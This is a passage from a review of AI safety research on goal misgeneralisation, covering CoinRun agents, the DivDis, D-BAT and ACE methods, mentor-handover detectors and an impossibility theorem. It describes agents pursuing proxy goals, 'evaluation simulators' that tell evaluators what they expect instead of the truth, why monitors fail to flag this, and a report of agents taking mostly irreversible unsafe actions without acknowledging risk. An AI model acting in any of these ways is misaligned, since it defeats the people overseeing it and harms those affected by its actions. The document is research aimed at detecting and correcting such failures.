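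Difficult training examples cannot replace unlabelled conflict examples when the correlation is complete, because reweighting the training photographs cannot produce a cow on sand. The method could help when the data contain exceptions, since these are difficult for a model that relies on the proxy, but mislabelled and ambiguous photographs are difficult too.

### The claimed solution to CoinRun

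In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, who developed ACE, had already applied it to the agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level. They first trained an agent in the same way as Langosco and colleagues. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward, and recorded images from the first 50 steps of each.

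ACE used these images and the original rewards to produce two candidate reward functions, which turned out to correspond to reaching the right end and getting the coin. A person looked at one typical high-reward image for each candidate and picked the coin candidate, providing one bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward. A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximized the average of the two candidates.

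| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| **Random mixture of moving and jumping right** | 55.50% |
| **Standard training** | 59.13% |
| **ACE, prudent version** | 65.42% |
| **ACE with one bit of human feedback** | 71.70% |

Each figure comes from 50,000 test levels, so the differences are far too large to be due to the choice of levels. Some of the ACE agent's behaviour also shifted towards getting the coin. In one level, both agents jumped over the coin, but only the ACE agent went back for it, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

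"Solving" is too strong for this result, since the agent still missed the coin in 28% of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how many of these failures were deaths and how many were coins the agent ignored. They also give no score for an agent trained with the true reward on randomly placed coins, which would show how much room for improvement remained. The ACE agent had extra practice on the new kind of level, so some of its advantage could come from greater skill.

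The algorithm was proprietary at the time, and the paper describes its output but not how it worked, so other researchers could not have repeated the experiment from the paper. The 2025 paper by Daniels and colleagues gives a full loss function for classifiers, with a note that a patent is pending, but it does not revisit CoinRun. The evidence that the published method works on classifiers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can correct an agent's goal.

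### More cues than predictors

Nearly all of these experiments involved two known cues and two predictors. If the cows in the training photographs also always stood under a cloudy sky and the camels under a clear one, one predictor could learn the ground and the other the sky. The two would disagree often enough to satisfy any of the penalties, but neither would respond to the animal, so choosing between them would not help.

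Adding predictors works in a simple setting. Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads on points in a plane, and together the heads covered the whole range of straight boundaries that fit the labels. Benoit and colleagues found no such benefit on photographs. On Waterbirds with complete correlation, they took the network that had worked second best with each method and raised the number of predictors from two to five. The best predictor's worst-group accuracy stayed at 57.1% for D-BAT and around 50% for DivDis. The accuracy of DivDis fell with as many as 64 heads. The number of possible conflicts also grows quickly with the number of cues. Two cues with two values each can conflict in 2 ways, three cues in 6 and ten cues in 1,022. ACE in its basic form needs an assumed minimum for each of these conflicts.

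Benoit and colleagues also prove that a large number of very different predictors can all be useless. Suppose four unlabelled photographs all show cows. One predictor calls all four camels, and six others each call a different pair of them camels. Any two of these seven predictors disagree on at least half of the photographs, yet none gets more than half of them right. The same construction works for larger sets, with nearly twice as many predictors as inputs. A flexible network could represent all of these predictors, so training needs something besides disagreement to guide it towards useful ones.

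In practice, that depends largely on the network's design and pretraining. When Benoit and colleagues tried different networks with DivDis and D-BAT, the best was usually 10 to 20 points ahead of the second best, and no network was best on both datasets. A network's accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict how well it would do.

The best choice of network even depended on the unlabelled data. In one experiment with D-BAT, the training labels matched two proxies, one that a plain fully connected network tends to learn and one that ResNet-18 tends to learn. When the first proxy always conflicted with the intended cue in the unlabelled images, the plain network reached 89.2% accuracy and ResNet-18 only 56.7%. When the second proxy always conflicted with it instead, the plain network reached 55.4% and ResNet-18 77.0%. D-BAT trains its second model to disagree with the first on the unlabelled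 images, so the second model learns the intended cue only if the first learned the proxy that conflicts with that cue in those images.

### Disagreements that match no human concept

The predictors can also disagree without the second one learning a rival cue. Suppose all the labelled photographs were taken by day and all the unlabelled ones at dusk. The second predictor can rely on the ground, as the first does, but reverse its answer in dark photographs. It then fits every label and disagrees with the first predictor on every unlabelled photograph. This is ideal by D-BAT's measure, but the second predictor has learned nothing about animals. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when telling labelled from unlabelled data is easier than learning another cue.

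ACE reduces this risk by leaving most inputs alone, but Daniels and colleagues still list it as a limitation. The problem may be worse in tasks such as measurement tampering, where the untrusted examples are harder and also contain conflicts. Daniels and colleagues suggest a penalty that makes the network represent old and new inputs similarly, but they have not tested it with ACE.

Such failures are easy to notice in the benchmarks because the experimenters know both cues and can check each head against them. Someone who doesn't know the proxy sees only that two predictors disagree about certain inputs. In the experiment by Rubinstein and colleagues, the images with the most disagreement suggest that people can sometimes find the reason by looking. One was a drawing officially labeled "cowboy hat", but "comic book" would also have been reasonable.

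### Who chooses between the predictors

The few labels used to choose between the predictors must come from conflict examples and must reflect the intended cue. Conflict examples are easy to find once the predictors have separated the cues, because they are the inputs on which the predictors disagree. Getting labels that reflect the intended cue is harder when people can't recognize the right answer themselves. A person can see whether a photograph shows a cow, or whether the character in CoinRun is touching the coin. But in Friedl and colleagues' example of judging code, the predictors would disagree about bugs that the engineer can't notice, so using the engineer's labels would lead to choosing the wrong predictor.

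## Tests of whether an agent can notice that its goal is in doubt

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE separate rival cues before deployment, using unlabelled inputs on which the cues conflict. Without such inputs, an agent first encounters conflicting cues after deployment. It could still avoid pursuing the wrong goal by recognizing that the situation is unfamiliar and handing control to a mentor (a person or system that knows the intended goal).

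### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this idea on the agent that runs past the coin in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent with the coin always at the right end and a second, the mentor, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever a detector's score crossed a threshold, the mentor chose the next action, and control then returned to the first agent.

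Trinh and colleagues set no limit on how often the agent could ask a mentor for help, because the cost of a mentor's time varies between applications. They tried many thresholds and compared the detectors at settings where the agent asked for help on the same share of steps.

Five of the detectors measured how undecided the agent was, for example by the probability of its most likely action or the entropy of its action probabilities. Two others used Deep SVDD, a method for detecting novel inputs. The method trains a network to map inputs from the training levels into the smallest possible sphere, then scores a new input by how far from the sphere's centre the network maps it. One of these detectors used the raw image as input, and the other the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer.

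All seven detectors did better than never asking for help. But asking for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, clearly beat the five measures of indecision and did about as well as Deep SVDD.

Moving the coin hardly changed how undecided the agent was overall. Trinh and colleagues set their thresholds using the training levels. With a threshold that 20% of training steps would have crossed, the agent asked for help on close to 20% of test steps. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin. With Deep SVDD on activations, it asked throughout the level, with no apparent connection to the coin.

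To find out how much better a detector could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies on the test levels to choose when to hand control to the mentor. Training on the test levels would be impossible in most real applications. Both policies did far better than any detector, and even better than the mentor alone. The policy that used the raw image handed over on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that used the agent's activations handed over on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where many of the coins lay.

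Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because asking for help near ledges may have worked well enough that the policy never needed a faint signal from the coin. Langosco and colleagues had found that the coin still influenced a similar agent a little. Training a classifier to detect the coin's presence from each layer would test more directly whether the agent represents it.

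### When the mentor keeps control

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut summarizes a follow-up experiment by Czempin and colleagues (2026) in which a single request gave the mentor control for the rest of the level. The baseline decided at random at the start of each level whether to hand over control.

Two simple rules did best. With one, the agent asked for help when its most likely action had a low probability, and with the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step. An ensemble of policies and both versions of Deep SVDD did not beat the baseline. Plaut describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

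The fixed-probability rule works as a timing rule, because a level that takes longer gives it more chances to ask. If the probability per step is q, the probability of having asked by step t is

1 − (1 − q)^t.

Suppose q = 0.005 and the agent happens to touch the coin after 50 steps in half of the levels. In the other half, it misses the coin and waits at the wall until time runs out after 1,000 steps. The rule hands over 22% of the levels the agent would have solved and 99% of those it would have failed. A rule applied only at the start that handed over the same total number of levels would hand over 61% of each group.

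The same rule was the random baseline in the earlier experiment. There, the mentor chose only one action per request, so a longer level led to more requests but not to a larger share of steps with help. The change in the mentor's role probably also explains why low confidence became a useful signal. A request at the wall achieves little if the agent regains control one step later and turns back to the wall, but it can be enough if the mentor stays in control and goes back for the coin. Both successful rules may therefore be responding to the agent's failure to finish the level, not to the misplaced coin.

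### Why a misplaced coin looks ordinary

The test levels contain the same coins, walls and ledges as the training levels. Only the relation between the coin and the wall has changed, and the coin covers few pixels. Plaut suggests this kind of change is subtler than those novelty detectors usually have to find.

Suppose half the training photographs show cows on grass and half show camels on sand. A detector could score a photograph by adding the negative logarithms of the training frequencies of its animal and its ground. A cow on sand would then score log 2 + log 2 ≈ 1.39, the same as a cow on grass. A detector that scored the animal and ground as a pair would give a cow on grass 0.69 and a cow on sand an infinite score, because that pair never occurred in training.

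The training data therefore contain enough information to recognize the combination as new. But almost every new image contains some new combination, such as a particular monster above a particular ledge, and most of these are irrelevant to the goal. A detector that responded to all of them would trigger a request for help on almost every new image.

An agent's confidence in its actions doesn't show whether its goal is in doubt. A probability of 0.99 for one action means that the policy strongly prefers that action, but it doesn't show whether the designers wanted the agent to reach the coin or the wall. An agent that has learned to move right can be confident about jumping over a ledge with a coin on it.

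Disagreement within an ensemble is informative only if its members have learned different goals. If each of five policies is equally likely to learn either of two goals, about 94% of such ensembles contain some disagreement. If each policy has a 99% chance of learning the same one of those goals, such as going right, only about 5% do. The same reasoning applies to reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's responses. If better responses in the data are nearly always longer, and length is by far the more available cue, several reward models trained on those data will probably all reward length.

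### Asking for help after other changes

These detectors did badly for reasons beyond the misplaced coin. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over in 19 environments, including grid worlds, video games and simulated robot tasks. The changes between training and test included larger mazes, harder levels and new block colours. Because the goal stays the same, these changes mainly test whether an agent can recognize the limits of its skill.

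An agent could hand control to the mentor and later take it back, but each step the mentor took reduced the agent's reward by a fraction α of the average reward per step. At α = 1, an agent that always left control to the mentor earned about zero. Danesh and colleagues averaged performance over a range of α values so that the comparison did not depend on a single penalty.

They also had to set the thresholds without using the test levels, so they simulated the handover on training levels, with a deliberately undertrained agent asking for help and the fully trained agent as its mentor. This requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will do after deployment. In most environments, though not in CoinRun, these thresholds worked almost as well as those chosen with full knowledge of the test.

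No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random was among the strongest methods. Scores based on the agent's confidence clearly beat Deep SVDD in 10 environments. Policies trained on the test levels to decide when to ask substantially outperformed the practical methods in 10 environments. A threshold on a single score therefore seems a poor way to decide when to ask, even when the goal is not in doubt.

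### What the timing rule cannot catch

Plaut points out that the timing rule works in CoinRun only because reaching the wall does no harm. The level continues, and the mentor can still go back for the coin.

In the mazes where Abdel Sadek and colleagues usually placed the cheese on a dish, reaching the dish without the cheese ended the episode. If a mouse reaches the dish in 20 steps, it will have asked for help in less than 10% of levels under the rule with q = 0.005. Raising this to 90% would take a q of about 0.11, but the mouse would then ask just as often in levels of that length where the cheese is on the dish. An assistant that immediately books the wrong flight would also count as efficient under a timing rule.

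Other signals can arrive earlier, but they also have limits. Shah and colleagues gave their sphere agent its past reward as part of its input, so a separate rule could have stopped the agent after the first unexpected penalties. That rule would require someone to keep measuring the reward after deployment, and it would act only after some harm had occurred. OATML (2019), a machine-learning group at Oxford, tried to predict catastrophes in CoinRun and found this much easier over a short time window than a long one, but a short warning leaves a mentor little time to intervene. If the wrong goal had never caused a catastrophe in training, a predictor trained on past catastrophes would also have no examples of the ones it causes.

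### Warning signs in language models

Plaut knows of no systematic study of goal misgeneralization in language models, but he and his colleagues tested a related signal by giving 15 models multiple-choice questions from five datasets. The probability a model gave its chosen answer helped predict whether that answer was correct, and the predictions were better for more capable models. In models fine-tuned for chat, however, the probabilities did not match the rates of correct answers. A low probability can indicate that a model lacks knowledge, but it may not reveal a misgeneralized goal, because a model that has learned to give the answer an evaluator expects could give that answer a high probability even when it is false.

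In another experiment, 12 models used software tools to carry out 144 simulated tasks. One version of the prompt told them to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. On a scale from 0 to 3, this raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. A prompt that only mentioned that quitting was possible raised safety by 0.17. No control prompt asked for safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement.

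Without such a prompt, agents may give little warning. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents took 97% of their unsafe actions without acknowledging any risk, and that 75% of these actions were irreversible. Noticing a first mistake made little difference to whether agents recovered. In software engineering, they recovered in 76% of cases whether or not they had noticed, and in tasks that involved operating a computer, the rates were 18% and 16%. These figures cover mistakes of all kinds and don't show how often the goal was wrong, but a rule that intervened only when the agent expressed doubt would have missed nearly all of the unsafe actions.

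### The impossibility result

An agent can recognize that a situation is unfamiliar and still not know which goal to pursue there. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues shows this, because it covers agents that know exactly how their situation has changed.

Let U be the objective that the designers use in training, Ũ another objective, and S the set of training distributions. As before, an environment is ambiguous if U and Ũ have the same optimal policies on every distribution in S. The theorem uses three more definitions.

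- An *agent* is a function that takes a distribution and returns a policy for it. It is *robustly capable* on S if its policy is optimal for every distribution in S.
- Ũ *diverges substantially* from U if there is some distribution where every policy that is optimal for Ũ does far worse by U than the best policy would. Friedl and colleagues set no numerical limit for "far worse".
- Training is *indifferent* between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may return either.

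Suppose that the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, and that training may return any agent that is robustly capable on S. The proof then has three steps.

1. Consider an agent that pursues Ũ optimally under every distribution.
2. On the training distributions, its policies are also optimal for U because of the ambiguity. It is therefore robustly capable, and training may return it.
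3. On the distribution where the objectives diverge, it still pursues Ũ skilfully and does far worse by U than the best policy would.

In CoinRun, U could be reaching the coin and Ũ could be reaching the right end. An agent that knew the coin had moved could still go to the right end.

Friedl and colleagues apply the result to *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about facts its developers cannot observe. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the world. The alternative is an *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answer the evaluator would believe.

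If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the honest agent and the evaluation simulator are both optimal in training, and a training method that favours neither may return the simulator. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. For example, if an engineer approves nine out of ten programs that contain a certain bug, an agent that honestly calls these programs incorrect agrees with the engineer only one time in ten, so training favours the false answer.

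These results assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question is about the value of one of those variables. The result about predictable mistakes also requires that the agent's answers affect the world only through its reward. The general theorem about ambiguous goals does not require this.

The most doubtful assumption is indifference, meaning that the training method may return any robustly capable agent. According to the paper's abstract, no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, but the theorem covers only methods that are indifferent in this sense. Gradient descent strongly favours some cues over others. That preference could lead to the intended goal, though in CoinRun it led to a different one.

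### Information that could settle the goal

The theorem no longer applies if one of its conditions fails. Adding training situations where the two goals require different actions, such as ones with coins in random places, removes the ambiguity. In the programming example, developers could plant subtle bugs themselves, so they would know the right label even when the engineer would miss the bug.

Better measurement can have the same effect. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers had to infer its position from the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope in 1846. Once developers can observe a previously hidden fact, they can reward correct answers about it, but they are unlikely to ever observe every fact they want to ask about.

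Information about a model's internals could let developers choose between agents that behave identically in training, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using it for feedback. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a small example, an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The problem was visible in the tree before any test, and the agent did get stuck when the goal or the lava moved. But getting stuck looks more like a loss of skill than competent pursuit of another goal, and a large neural network is much harder to read than a small tree.

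A mentor supplies the missing information after training. Because an agent that already pursues another goal might avoid asking for help, Plaut proposes making such requests part of training, for an agent designed to be uncertain about its objective. He and his colleagues have proved that such learning can work even when some mistakes are irreparable. Their algorithm asks the mentor to demonstrate the right action in unfamiliar states. Both the number of requests and the total reward lost compared with the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps. If the requests grew with the square root of the number of steps, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in the first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in the first million.

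The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, and that the agent can measure this similarity exactly. If states count as similar when their pixels are nearly the same, the first assumption fails in CoinRun, because moving the coin changes only a few pixels but can reverse the direction the agent should go. A suitable measure would have to rate the images before and after the move as very different, and designing one requires knowing that the coin matters.
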